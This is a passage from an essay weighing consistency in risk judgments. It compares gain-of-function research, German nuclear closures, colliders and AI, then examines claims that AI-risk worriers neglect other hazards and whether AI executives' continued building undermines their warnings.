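Fouchier answered in 2015 that these averages didn't apply to his laboratory, which took extra precautions such as vaccinating its staff. He calculated that an accident of this kind would happen there less than once in 33 billion years. That rate is at least three million times lower than Lipsitch and Inglesby's estimate.

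Fouchier had a fair point that an ordinary laboratory's record may overstate the danger in an unusually careful one. But his estimate is so low that it is hard to believe. If there were a 1 in 1,000 chance that his reasoning was flawed, and the risk in that case were Lipsitch and Inglesby's lower figure, the total risk would be 1 in 10 million a year, or 3,300 times what he calculated. The flu pandemic of 1977 is another reason for doubt. Many virologists think it began with a laboratory accident or a vaccine trial, because the virus was nearly identical to strains from the early 1950s.

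The higher estimate has problems too. It depends on a few infections with other pathogens and on a death rate that nobody could know, because a virus may become milder as it adapts to people. Gryphon Scientific, a consultancy that studied the question for the US government, mostly compared the risks of different experiments with one another. It found too little data on human error in laboratories to give reliable absolute figures.

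American policy changed several times without the dispute being settled:

| Date | What the US government did |
|---|---|
| October 2014 | Paused new funding for experiments that might make flu, SARS or MERS viruses more dangerous |
| December 2017 | Ended the pause and introduced a special review for the riskiest proposals |
| May 2024 | Announced broader rules, to take effect a year later |
| May 2025 | Ordered agencies to suspend funding for "dangerous gain-of-function" research and write a new policy |
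| July 2026 | Stopped funding such research and tightened oversight of foreign collaboration |

The latest policy on gain-of-function research, reported in CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, bans federal funding for seven kinds of experiment. These include work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, according to Huxiu's *美国高风险病原体研究新规引发科学界争议* (2026). An independent committee, rather than the funding agency, will review projects that may fall under the ban. Researchers who break the rules can lose federal life-science funding for up to five years.

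SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even scientists who wanted tighter control fear the vague wording will complicate the rules. Lipsitch told reporters that the policy could be too loose or too strict. About half of the 40 projects suspended in 2025 were on tuberculosis, which spreads slowly and is treatable. Such research seems to have little in common with making a pandemic flu virus, and stopping it could lead to deaths. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes a separate biosafety policy that would cover all biohazards but remove unnecessary requirements for low-risk research.

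Virus research that leads to better vaccines could benefit people everywhere, but a pandemic would also put them all at risk. Lipsitch and Inglesby argued that safer research could provide much of the same knowledge. If they are right, the extra benefit of the dangerous experiments has to justify them, and that benefit may be small.

### Nuclear power and coal

Nuclear power has the longest record of the four, so we can compare deaths directly. Our World in Data, a research site, estimates that coal causes about 25 deaths per terawatt-hour, mostly from air pollution, and nuclear power about 0.03, including the accidents at Chernobyl and Fukushima. A terawatt-hour is roughly what 150,000 Europeans use in a year. A town of that size would have about 25 early deaths a year if it ran on coal, and one every 33 years if it ran on nuclear power.

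The death rate for nuclear power depends on how many cancers we attribute to Chernobyl, and some estimates run as high as 60,000 deaths. Reactors had generated roughly 97,000 terawatt-hours by 2021, so that many deaths would raise the nuclear rate to about 0.65 per terawatt-hour, and coal would still be nearly 40 times as deadly. Cleaner coal plants also narrow the gap. Researchers attributed about 1,600 American deaths to pollution from coal plants in 2020, or roughly two per terawatt-hour, which is still about 70 times the standard nuclear figure.

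After the Fukushima accident in 2011, Germany closed eight of its 17 reactors and decided to phase out the rest. The economists Stephen Jarvis, Olivier Deschenes and Akshaya Jha compared what German power plants did with what a statistical model predicted they would have done if the reactors had stayed open. They found that coal and imported electricity had replaced most of the lost power. In 2019 they estimated that the extra air pollution was killing about 1,100 people a year. In the version of the study published in 2022, they estimated the total cost to society at €3 billion to €8 billion a year, mostly from these deaths.

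If the reactors had melted down at the worldwide rate of one per 1,300 reactor-years, the ten closed by the end of 2017 would have had one meltdown every 130 years. For the closures to save as many people as the pollution killed, each meltdown would have to kill about 143,000 people, more than twice the highest of the Chernobyl estimates above.

Defenders of the phase-out reply that coal use fell as well. Germany roughly halved its coal power between 2010 and 2023 while greatly expanding wind and solar. This doesn't answer the criticism, because the new wind and solar power could have replaced more coal if the reactors had kept running. A better reply is that renewables might have grown more slowly without the phase-out, because both had been part of the same political programme since 2000. If so, a comparison that changes only the reactors exaggerates the harm.

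Another objection is that the 1,100 deaths are a statistical estimate, so nobody can identify the victims, and many would have been elderly people who lost a few years of life. A reactor accident can also force whole towns to move, and nuclear waste stays dangerous for thousands of years. These harms are real, but coal causes comparable ones, since mines displace villages and carbon dioxide warms the climate for centuries.

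### Is this the clearest case of irrational inconsistency?

Most comparisons between hazards leave out their benefits. In this case, both technologies produce electricity, both kill people who never agreed to the danger, and Germany was partly choosing between them. That makes it much harder to attribute their different treatment to benefits or consent. Dread may explain why people wanted the reactors closed, but the calculation above suggests that dread would have to outweigh a great many deaths.

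The order in which Germany closed its plants seems hardest to defend. It closed its reactors before its coal plants, though even a country that disliked both could have closed the coal plants first. Refusing to build new reactors is easier to justify, because they are expensive and often finish late, and the money might save more lives if spent on wind power. So the case against Germany's policy is about as clear as any in public policy, but it applies only to closing working reactors when coal plants could have closed instead.

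### Which precedent most resembles AI?

| Case | Who gained | Who was in danger | Could people recover from the worst outcome? | What the estimates relied on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First atomic test | The Allies | Everyone | No | Well-understood physics |
| Colliders | Physicists, and perhaps everyone later | Everyone | No | Physics and astronomical observations |
| Virus research | Researchers, and perhaps everyone | Everyone | Probably, after enormous losses | A few accidents and disputed models |
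| Nuclear power | Electricity users | Mainly people in the region | Mostly | Decades of operation |
| Advanced AI | AI companies and users, and perhaps everyone | Everyone | Not from extinction | Expert judgment |

People often compare AI with nuclear technology. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) says both could cause irreversible, global harm, but notes that fission needs rare materials and complex facilities, whereas people can cheaply copy a released AI model. In that respect AI is more like a virus, which also multiplies through copying.

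Virus research seems the closest precedent to AI partly because its defenders promise medical benefits, many laboratories can do it, and experts disagree about the risk by a factor of millions. Bethe could settle the fear of igniting the atmosphere by calculating that nitrogen wouldn't burn, but nobody has a theory of AI that could show a system will stay under control. The main weakness of the virus comparison is that even a terrible pandemic would probably leave survivors, while people who worry about AI fear that it would leave none.

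The recent ban also covers an even closer parallel, "mirror life", meaning microbes built from mirror images of the molecules in natural organisms. In theory, these could threaten all life on Earth. Nobody has made one, so there are no accidents to count, and scientists disagree about whether a ban is premature. The US government still refused to fund the research. Refusing government funding would do little to stop advanced AI, because private companies pay for most of it. Restricting private research on pathogens would also need a new law from Congress.

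Anyone who says governments shouldn't restrict AI on the basis of disputed probabilities should therefore say whether the 2014 pause was also a mistake. They might answer that laboratories had a record of infections, while AI has no record of near-extinctions, but that answer doesn't cover mirror life. They could also oppose both restrictions, which would be consistent.

People who want to stop AI also need to be consistent about colliders. Tegmark, who now campaigns against the race to build superintelligence, called a collider risk of one in a trillion a year "reassuringly small" in his paper with Bostrom. That is consistent with his fears about AI, which rest on a probability billions of times higher. But someone who says that no company may take any risk with everyone's life would have had to oppose the LHC as well. Someone who defends nuclear power by citing its low death toll can't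 dismiss AI's low death toll without explaining the difference. The best explanation is that reactors have been running for decades and a meltdown has limits that physicists understand, while the AI systems people fear most don't exist yet.

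## Do people who worry about AI neglect nuclear war, pandemics and climate change?

People who talk mostly about AI can seem to have forgotten threats that already exist, such as nuclear weapons, dangerous viruses and climate change. On 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety published its statement on extinction from AI. Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023) replied the same day, in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, that a global priority should be urgent as well as important. They wrote that the world was still in a pandemic, that Russian aggression in Ukraine had made nuclear war an imminent threat, and that catastrophic climate change had very likely begun.

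Their complaint can be read as a charge of selective neglect, meaning that people who worry about AI ignore other hazards that are comparable by their own standards. Price quotes a harsher version from the Washington Post, in which critics said that these people obsess "over one kind of catastrophe to the exclusion of many others".

Many critics worry more about what AI is already doing. Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, collect examples from the press. Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute said that focusing entirely on threats to humanity takes attention away from things that matter now. Frederike Kaltheuner of Human Rights Watch would rather concentrate on known problems such as misinformation, biased data and the loss of privacy. Noema's *The Illusion Of AI's Existential Risk* calls extinction by a rogue AI extremely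 unlikely and prioritizes preventing suffering that existing technology can cause.

Some critics make a stronger claim, that talking about extinction makes other problems worse. An editorial in *Nature* argued in 2023 that such talk fuels a race between nations to build AI and lets a narrow group of technology executives dominate the debate. The philosopher David Thorstad adds that politicians can use such talk to divert attention from their failure to deal with present harms. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that Britain's House of Lords also warned policymakers against being distracted. The paper also says that a focus on extinction suits wealthy groups in rich countries, while misinformation is already doing damage in places such as Kenya.

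Gowers, by contrast, used to worry about climate change and neglect AI. Until 2026 he resisted thinking about AI because he was afraid of what it might oblige him to do. He wondered whether, if he came to believe that AI had a 30% chance of killing everyone within five years, he could look his one-year-old grandson in the face without making a big effort to reduce the risk. He changed his mind after the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman asked him to join the advisory panel of a new AI safety institute. Gowers is only one person, but his account shows that people can ignore a hazard without having judged it to be small.

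### What people who worry about AI say and fund

The signatories of the 2023 statement at least acknowledged pandemics and nuclear war, but Lazar and colleagues noticed that the statement leaves out climate change.

Funding is better evidence than signatures of whether people who worry about AI neglect other hazards, and some of the funders most concerned about AI also pay for work on those hazards. Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, has long funded both AI safety and biosecurity, and Longview Philanthropy has supported work on AI, biosecurity and nuclear weapons.

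Total spending is less useful for judging who neglects what, because governments provide most of the money for older hazards. In the early 2020s, the US Congress gave nuclear non-proliferation programmes more than $2 billion a year, far more than any charity spent on AI safety. Private money for nuclear security is much scarcer. The MacArthur Foundation, then the largest private funder in the field, announced in 2021 that it would leave. People who worry about AI didn't cause this shortage of private money, but they could help to reduce it.

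### How forecasters rank the hazards

Someone who thinks AI is by far the most likely cause of extinction isn't, by their own standards, neglecting nuclear war when they concentrate on AI. The best evidence on how informed people compare the two risks comes from the 2022 Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament, which Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues describe in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (2025). The superforecasters' 0.38% for extinction from AI by 2100 comes from this tournament.

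The tournament counted a fall in the world's population below 5,000 as extinction, and the deaths of more than 10% of humanity within five years as a catastrophe. Hadshar gives the median forecasts for AI, the Forecasting Research Institute's *What do XPT forecasts tell us about nuclear risk* gives those for nuclear weapons, and Williams, in *What do XPT results tell us about biorisk?*, gives those for disease:

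| Cause, by 2100 | Extinction: superforecasters | Extinction: specialists | Catastrophe: superforecasters | Catastrophe: specialists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI | 0.38% | 3% | 2.13% | 12% |
| Nuclear weapons | 0.074% | 0.55% | 4% | 8% |
| Engineered pathogens | 0.01% | 1% | 0.8% | 3% |
| Natural pathogens | 0.0018% | 0.01% | 1% | 0.85% |

Both groups thought AI the most likely cause of extinction, but superforecasters thought nuclear weapons almost twice as likely as AI to kill a tenth of humanity. Several doubted that even a global nuclear war would reach people in remote places such as Pacific islands, and forecasters disagreed about how much smoke from burning cities would cool the climate.

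Whether AI or nuclear war ranks higher depends on what we are trying to prevent. If every catastrophe short of extinction killed 10% of eight billion people, the superforecasters' figures would imply about 44 million expected deaths from AI by 2100 and 37 million from nuclear weapons. At 20%, the order reverses, with about 58 million expected deaths from AI and 69 million from nuclear weapons. Someone who accepts these forecasts should therefore worry about both to a similar degree if they count only people alive today, but put AI first if they care most about humanity's survival.

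The table has no row for climate change, which fits poorly with the other risks. The case for giving it priority is that it is already causing serious harm, and this case doesn't depend on any estimate of the chance of extinction.

The specialists' figures need more caution than the superforecasters'. Only 29 AI experts, 13 nuclear experts and seven experts on biological risk gave the extinction forecasts in the table. Each group judged its own subject, so comparing the specialists' figures across hazards also means comparing different people. The organisers had also recruited partly among people who study existential risk. In the discussion of the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, a reader quotes a passage from the full report stating that about 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters.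 Concern about AI is common in that movement.

Participants who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher estimates for biological and nuclear risks. This is good evidence against the idea that people worried about AI think everything else is safe. The correlation could partly reflect a habit of choosing high numbers, and it doesn't show how anyone spends their time.

### What has happened since the tournament

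The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* compared forecasts with outcomes on the first 38 questions to have answers. Participants badly underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and AI experts gave it 8.6%, but it did. Forecasters were also too optimistic about climate technology. Machines captured about 10,000 tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, while the superforecasters' median forecast was 320,000.

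These errors are a reason to take both AI and climate change more seriously than the participants did. But we can't use them to decide whose extinction estimates to trust, because accuracy on the short-run questions had almost no correlation with views on long-run risk.

Faster progress does matter to the forecasters' own reasoning. In a survey after the tournament, Hadshar reports, superforecasters raised their median estimate of extinction by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% when told to assume that artificial general intelligence would arrive by 2070. (The first figure is below 0.38% because only some participants answered the survey.)

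A newer survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI*, reports similar results. Experts answered questions in May and June 2026 about catastrophes that kill more than a tenth of humanity. If AI matches or surpasses the best people at both mental and physical work by 2030, the median expert expects a 10% chance of an AI-related catastrophe by 2100 and a 15% chance of a catastrophe from any cause. If AI remains only a capable assistant, the chance of an AI-related catastrophe falls to 2%. The median expert attributes about two thirds of all catastrophic risk to AI in the first scenario and about 30% in the second.

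Whether it is reasonable to put AI first therefore depends heavily on how fast you expect it to improve. But even in the fast scenario, other causes account for a third of the risk, which is far too much to ignore.

### What the public worries about

The public has ranked the hazards very differently. In April 2023, Rethink Priorities asked 2,444 American adults to pick the most likely cause of human extinction. Nuclear war got 42%, a pandemic 8% and AI 4%, which put AI behind asteroids. *From Catastrophic to Concrete* (Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues, 2025) surveyed about 2,000 people in each of five countries and found that AI ranked below war, climate change, mental health and unemployment as a problem. The more recent survey in which a third of people put AI among their top concerns suggests this may be changing.

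If the forecasters are roughly right about extinction, the public was neglecting AI, not nuclear war, in 2023. But people aren't used to estimating such small probabilities. A reader of the tournament report noticed that the public gave estimates about a million times lower when the survey asked for odds, such as one in 1,000, instead of percentages. Nobody has shown that experts' estimates don't shift in the same way.

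In June 2023, Rethink Priorities estimated that 59% of Americans agreed with the Center for AI Safety's statement, which compares AI risk to pandemics and nuclear war, and 26% disagreed. Moss and Sleegers (2023), in *Why some people disagree with the CAIS statement on AI*, then asked a new sample to explain their answers. Of those who disagreed, 36% said other priorities were more important (43% of younger people and 28% of older people), and many mentioned climate change. Since 31% of this sample disagreed, about one respondent in nine rejected the statement for this reason.

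The comparison may have provoked some of the objections. One respondent wrote that AI was "not nuclear war bad", but someone who believes that could still think AI is quite bad. Moss and Sleegers point out that such people might still support action on AI. Mentioning nuclear war shows how serious the signatories think the danger is, but it also invites readers to decide which danger is worse.

### Do stories about extinction reduce concern about present harms?

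In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested the distraction claim in three experiments with 10,800 people in the United States and Britain. Participants read five headlines with short introductions about AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits, while a control group read none. They then rated what AI could do, how likely various outcomes were and how large their impact would be.

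Extinction headlines made people think AI was more capable of causing a catastrophe, by 0.28 points on a five-point scale in the first study and 0.25 in the third. Ratings of its capacity to cause immediate harm also rose, by 0.18 points in the first study and 0.12 in the third, though the increase in the third study was not significant after correcting for the number of tests. In every group, people thought immediate harms were more likely than existential ones.

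The closest the experiments came to finding a distraction was in the second study, where people who had read about extinction rated the impact of immediate harms 0.42 points lower on a ten-point scale. The difference just missed significance after the correction. The drop was probably chance, as the third study, with 4,800 people, did not find one (the estimate was 0.11 points higher).

This is strong evidence that reading a few alarming headlines doesn't make people stop caring about bias or lost jobs, but much weaker evidence about governments. A person can rate two dangers as serious without giving up anything, while a parliament has limited time for debate. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that the experiments leave open what happens to political agendas, funding and expertise.

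Swoboda and colleagues found no evidence that talk of extinction caused the boom in AI investment. A simpler explanation is that ChatGPT caused both the boom and the worry. They also point out that academics, politicians and civil society groups signed the 2023 statement alongside technology executives. One of the paper's authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on AI risk. To show that distraction happens in government, critics would need a case where officials dropped or delayed work on a present harm because they were focusing on extinction risk instead.

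### When it makes sense to concentrate on one hazard

People don't accuse heart surgeons of neglecting cancer, and patients would get worse care if every doctor divided their time equally between all diseases. Similarly, a computer scientist who believes nuclear war is just as dangerous as AI can still work on AI safety, because that is where their training is useful. Gowers reports that Tsimerman thinks an international treaty would do far more for AI safety than mathematicians can, but still wants mathematicians to contribute what they are good at.

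How much one more person or dollar would achieve matters too. Suppose that every doubling of spending on a hazard cuts its risk by the same percentage. Then the value of the next dollar is proportional to

p / s,

where p is the remaining probability of disaster and s is current spending. If one hazard has a 1% risk and gets $1 billion a year, and another has a 0.2% risk and gets $50 million, the next dollar does four times as much good on the second hazard, even though the first is five times as likely.

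The tournament's participants seem to have reasoned this way. When asked how they would divide an extra $10,000, or 100 new researchers, both superforecasters and experts gave AI the largest share. But when superforecasters were asked in the survey after the tournament to divide $50 billion as if nobody was spending anything yet, they gave more to nuclear risk than to AI. Someone can consistently think that nuclear war deserves more money in total and that the next dollar should go to AI.

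However, this argument may stop holding as funding changes. Someone who chose to work on AI risk ten years ago because hardly anyone else did should check whether that is still true, now that the field has attracted more funding and nuclear security has lost its main private funder. A hazard may also get little money because there is little anyone can do about it, so low spending alone isn't enough reason to work on it. Gowers writes that if mathematicians could lower the probability of extinction by 0.1%, they would save more than eight million lives on average. That is a good reason to help if they can achieve it, but nobody has shown that they can.

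Timing can also justify unequal attention. Lazar and colleagues argued that if dangerous AI was still a long way off, more urgent harms should come first. But a distant danger can be urgent if preparing for it takes a long time. If an asteroid were due in thirty years and deflecting it took twenty-five, we would have to start soon.

### Hazards that overlap

AI risk is often connected to these other hazards, but the charge of neglect assumes they are separate. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from LLMs*, the median expert put the yearly risk of a human-caused epidemic with over 100,000 deaths at 0.3%. The estimate rose to 1.5% if AI reached certain benchmarks, such as matching expert teams at solving problems in virology experiments. Over ten years, those yearly risks compound to 3% and 14%.

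AI accounts for four fifths of the higher yearly figure, but the deaths would be from disease. Someone trying to stop AI models from helping with a biological attack is therefore also working on pandemics. Checking orders for synthetic DNA would help whether the attacker had learned from an AI model or a textbook.

*Current and Near-Term AI as a Potential Existential Risk Factor* (2022) argues that existing AI systems can increase the existential risk from other sources. This weakens the contrast between present and future harms. If misinformation makes it harder for governments to handle a nuclear crisis, for example, reducing it would help with both a present harm and a future risk. But this overlap doesn't fully answer the charge of neglect, because making AI safer does little about the thousands of nuclear warheads that already exist.

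### What real neglect would look like

Whether someone neglects a hazard depends on what they believe about the risks, so we can't tell just by counting how often they mention it. *Is it so much to ask for a nice reliable aggregated x-risk* gives loosely held estimates of existential catastrophe by 2100: 50% for AI, 1% for an engineered pandemic, 0.3% for nuclear war and 0.1% for climate change. Someone with those beliefs could spend nine tenths of their time on AI without neglecting anything by their own standards. They may have the probabilities badly wrong, which is a different mistake from neglect.

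Many accusations of neglect are probably disagreements of this kind. *Why They Disagree* (Koçak, Puranam and Truong, 2026) used language models to compare the arguments of guests on a popular technology podcast. Optimists and pessimists about extinction differed mainly in their forecasts and their beliefs about causes, rather than in their values. Yann LeCun and Roman Yampolskiy, for instance, both treat human extinction as unacceptable. Podcast guests aren't a representative sample, but the finding fits the public dispute. LeCun thinks AI doom is much less likely than nuclear war, while Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic, wrote that "no other human activity poses this level of danger", according to Axios. If they believe what they say, they should worry about different risks.

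The charge of neglect would be fair against someone who thinks nuclear war and an AI catastrophe are about equally likely, agrees that money would do as much good on either, and still opposes a cheap measure against nuclear war because it isn't about AI. It would also be fair against someone who confidently calls the other hazards minor without ever having looked into them. Supporting an AI policy without asking whether it makes war more likely would be worse, because it could add to a danger the person claims to take seriously. A whole movement would show neglect if it kept putting money into AI after its own members concluded that the next dollar would do more good elsewhere.

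The same test applies to people who demand caution about nuclear power or genetically modified crops but not about AI. An anti-nuclear campaigner has no duty to campaign about AI, any more than an AI researcher has to join a disarmament group. But the campaigner would be inconsistent to reject caution about AI on grounds they wouldn't accept for reactors. Similarly, someone who wants modified crops banned because they might spread and be impossible to recall has at least as much reason to worry about an AI system that could do the same.

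They could answer that farmers already grow modified crops, whereas nobody has built an uncontrollable AI. That difference is real, but it supports waiting only if people would still have time to act after someone built one. They could also say that an uncontrollable AI is much less likely than an ecological disaster, but then they would need to give the same kind of estimate that critics demand from people who worry about AI. If they wanted crops banned without such an estimate, they can't consistently require one before considering limits on AI.

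## Does a speaker's own inconsistency count against what they say about AI?

A father who smokes tells his son not to, because smoking is addictive and bad for his health. The son replies that his father smokes too and has no right to lecture him. Aikin (2008), in *Tu Quoque Arguments and the Significance of Hypocrisy*, uses this exchange to explain why textbooks call tu quoque a fallacy. Cigarettes damage lungs whether or not the father smokes, so the son's reply doesn't show that his father is wrong about smoking.

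Aikin thinks the son still has a point if the father expects to be taken at his word. An authority is useful only if they tell us what they really believe, and actions can be better evidence of that than words. This matters more for AI than for smoking. Anyone can look up the studies on lung cancer, and other physicists could check Bethe's reasons for thinking the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. But Hubinger's 10% is a personal judgement, so its value depends largely on how honest and well informed he is.

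Even then, an inconsistency counts against someone's sincerity only if it is habitual, recent and between similar cases. Aikin describes a vegetarian who once gives in to a plate of ribs, which shows a weak will rather than a false belief. An atheist who was an altar boy thirty years ago has changed his mind. A father who sends his child to bed at 7:30 but stays up himself isn't applying a double standard, because children need more sleep.

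### Truth, sincerity, standing and fairness

An accusation of inconsistency can put four different things in doubt:

| What is in doubt | Example | What would help to settle it |
|---|---|---|
| Whether the claim is true | A researcher warns of extinction but uses a chatbot every day | Evidence about AI |
| Whether the speaker believes it | An executive sees a 25% chance of disaster and keeps building | What the speaker has given up, and what they said before they had a stake |
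| Whether the speaker may blame others | A company condemns a rival for racing while racing itself | Whether the company has stopped, or admits its own part |
| Whether the speaker applies the standard fairly | A skeptic calls forecasts of doom guesswork but trusts forecasts of cures | A relevant difference between the forecasts |

The researcher's chatbot habit has no bearing on whether a future system could kill everyone. But people's behavior can be evidence about whether their advice is practical. If executives keep calling for slower progress and none of them slows down, perhaps no company can do so alone. Aikin points out that such inconsistency can help the person accused of it, which he calls "tu quoque judo". Al Gore's flights show how hard it is to avoid carbon emissions without government action, which was part of Gore's case. Similarly, if an executive can't slow down alone, that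 supports rules that bind every company. We should first check that they can't, since almost anyone could use this excuse.

Whether someone has the standing to condemn an act is a separate question from whether the act is wrong. In 2003 Israel's ambassador to Britain said that nothing could justify Palestinian attacks on civilians. In *Casting the First Stone* (2006), the philosopher G. A. Cohen asked whether the ambassador was in a position to condemn the attacks. On Cohen's account, critics can lose this standing by having done something similar, or by sharing responsibility for what they condemn. An AI company that condemns a rival for racing could lose its standing in both ways, if it is racing too and its own releases made the rival hurry, but the rival may still be reckless.

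Standing matters for blame but much less for warnings. If an engineer who helped design a plane warned that it had a dangerous fault, passengers would still want to know. One dispute about standing can also lead to another. A later paper with the same main title, *Casting the first stone*, argues that Cohen had no standing to make his criticism of Israel, because it was ungrounded and motivated by anger.

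Barceló Aspeitia (2020), in *Whataboutisms and Inconsistency*, uses a scene from the television drama *The Good Wife* to show what an unfairly applied standard can reveal. A wedding planner refuses to serve a gay couple because her religion forbids her to help sinners marry. A lawyer gets her to admit that she has planned weddings for divorced people, whom Jesus did condemn. Turning away divorced couples too would make the planner consistent, but it wouldn't satisfy the lawyer, who suspects that religion was never the real reason for the refusal.

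Barceló Aspeitia thinks such a challenge is legitimate when there are good grounds for the suspicion, even if they don't prove it, and is otherwise only a distraction. Tracy Bowell, who wrote about whataboutism in 2023, also defends some uses of it. Suppose a company's lobbyist opposes AI rules on the grounds that they would hurt small start-ups, but supports other rules that hurt start-ups and help the company. It is reasonable to ask whether start-ups are the lobbyist's real concern, though the AI rules might still be bad.

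Asking "What about nuclear war?" can also be a way to question how thoroughly someone has thought. A later paper that Aikin co-wrote treats such questions as appeals to evidence about whether a person has considered everything relevant. Someone who calls AI the world's most important problem is comparing it with other problems, so it is fair to ask which ones they considered.

### Which judgment should change?

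Suppose a critic shows that someone fears AI but not pandemics, and that nothing justifies the difference. The person could become consistent by fearing AI less or pandemics more. Lumer (2011), in *Subjunctive Tu quoque Arguments*, describes the traditional view that this kind of objection, called tu quoque, is a legitimate request for coherence but not a good argument, because it gives no reason to drop one view rather than the other.

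We can work out which judgment should give way if we know how confident the person was in each. Say they were 80% confident that AI deserves urgent action and 40% confident that pandemics do, on separate evidence. The critic then persuades them that either both deserve it or neither does. Before that, the chance of "both" was 0.8 × 0.4 = 0.32 and the chance of "neither" was 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12. With the mixed cases ruled out, the probability that both deserve urgent action is

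0.32 / (0.32 + 0.12) ≈ 73%.

A critic who hoped to calm the speaker about AI has lowered the speaker's confidence about AI by seven points and raised it for pandemics by 33. If the speaker had started at only 10% for pandemics, the answer would be 31%, and the speaker should worry much less about AI.

Benthall finds it odd that talk of extinction causes alarm about AI rather than about the lack of nuclear disarmament or of preparation for engineered viruses, since AI might kill people through a virus or a nuclear war. He supports regulating AI and wants public health institutions to take engineered viruses more seriously, so he does not seem to be dismissing the worry about AI. O'Connell (2020) makes the general point in *Whataboutery* that "What about B?" can mean that we should do something about B as well as A.

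### People who warn about AI and keep building it

Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic on 8 September 2026, after three years there and at OpenAI working on pretraining, the stage in which a model acquires most of its abilities. He accused both companies of "gambling with our lives", and Hubinger publicly agreed. *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Hubinger also said Anthropic had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was "not clearly on track to" have one.

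Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, then said he agreed with Coxon much more than he disagreed. He had earlier told Axios there was a 25% chance of things going "really, really badly". Elon Musk has put the risk as high as 20%. He still develops AI through his company SpaceX, and Amodei and Coxon also still build it.

In *I Agree With Jacob*, the blogger paddo (2026) concludes that Amodei and Coxon agree about the danger but disagree about who should be in charge. Coxon had suggested a temporary ban on making models more capable, while Amodei wanted to slow down without halting. Stanciuc calls the situation a trap rather than hypocrisy, because everyone seems to believe in the danger but nobody thinks they can stop alone.

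Continuing to build AI is weak evidence that someone doesn't believe their own warning about it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that in a given year 5% of the employees who sincerely fear extinction resign over it, and so do 0.1% of those who only pretend to fear it. A sincere employee is then 50 times as likely to resign as a pretender. But 95% of sincere employees stay, compared with 99.9% of pretenders, so staying is almost no evidence of insincerity. It could be strong evidence only if most sincere employees would resign.

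Many skeptics think the warnings are advertising, because saying a product could end the world makes it sound powerful. Coxon denied that his posts were a "marketing stunt", according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026). *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) gives better evidence against the skeptics' view than a denial. Amodei was debating the danger of superintelligence in 2013, before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. In AI Impacts' 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers, most of them academics with no company affiliation, over half put the chance of extinction or similarly severe disempowerment at 10% or more.

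Someone's view in 2013 doesn't prove what they believe in 2026, as the altar boy shows. But Amodei can't have invented the danger to sell the products of a company he hadn't yet founded, and the survey makes it implausible that companies invented it. Companies may still choose when to talk about it, and Benthall notes that the latest warnings came as AI companies were about to sell shares to the public.

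Builders also have a motive to underestimate the danger. Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award for his work on deep learning, admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the idea that his life's work might do harm. In his letter to AI researchers (Bengio (2026), in *Bengio*), he calls this motivated reasoning. If this is common, people who keep building are more likely to underestimate the danger than to exaggerate it.

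### Would others build it anyway?

If a 25% chance of disaster meant a 25% chance of extinction, and the alternative were a world without advanced AI, then under the break-even formula the benefits of success would have to be at least a third as large as the loss. An executive may believe they are. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) writes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. But he also thinks that if careful companies didn't build AI, authoritarian powers might. If the risk would be 26% without Anthropic and 25% with it, Anthropic should continue even if AI brings no benefits.

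An example from Aikin supports this reply. A robber is holding up a train. The passengers could overpower him together, but anyone who tried it alone would be shot. A passenger who says that everyone should rush the robber is not a hypocrite for staying in his seat. An executive who wants all companies to slow down together might give the same reason for not slowing down alone.

The comparison is too generous, because a passenger who stays seated doesn't help the robber. A company that keeps building makes its rivals hurry. To see how much this matters, suppose there is a 20% chance of catastrophe if only careless companies build superintelligence. A careful company then joins them. It has a one in three chance of finishing first, in which case the risk is 15%. If a rival finishes first, the risk is r, which may be higher than 20% because of the extra competition. The total risk is

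(1/3 × 15%) + (2/3 × r),

which is equal to 20% when r is 22.5%. So the careful company makes things worse if it adds more than two and a half percentage points to the risk from its rivals.

The model leaves out the possibility that rivals copy the careful company's safety methods, which Amodei hopes for when he talks of a "race to the top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) objects to treating AI as a roll of "cosmic dice" with a fixed chance of disaster, because the risk depends on how people build it. He is right, and for the same reason a company can't assume that its presence helps. In *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) argues that competition makes every leading company invest too little in safety, and that Anthropic has avoided the worst incidents partly through luck.

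Bengio rejects the argument about rivals because he thinks no company or country is ready to build such AI safely. If he is right, the careful company's risk is also 20%, so joining can't lower the total risk in this model. He adds that each American company claims to be the only one that would use the technology morally, which can be true of at most one of them.

The claim that stopping would change nothing is weakest when it comes from the leading company. If that company is six months ahead of everyone else, stopping could delay superintelligence by up to six months. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) writes that Anthropic was in the lead in September 2026 and preparing to sell shares. He thinks it is a mistake to trust Amodei with the decision, even if Amodei's concern is genuine.

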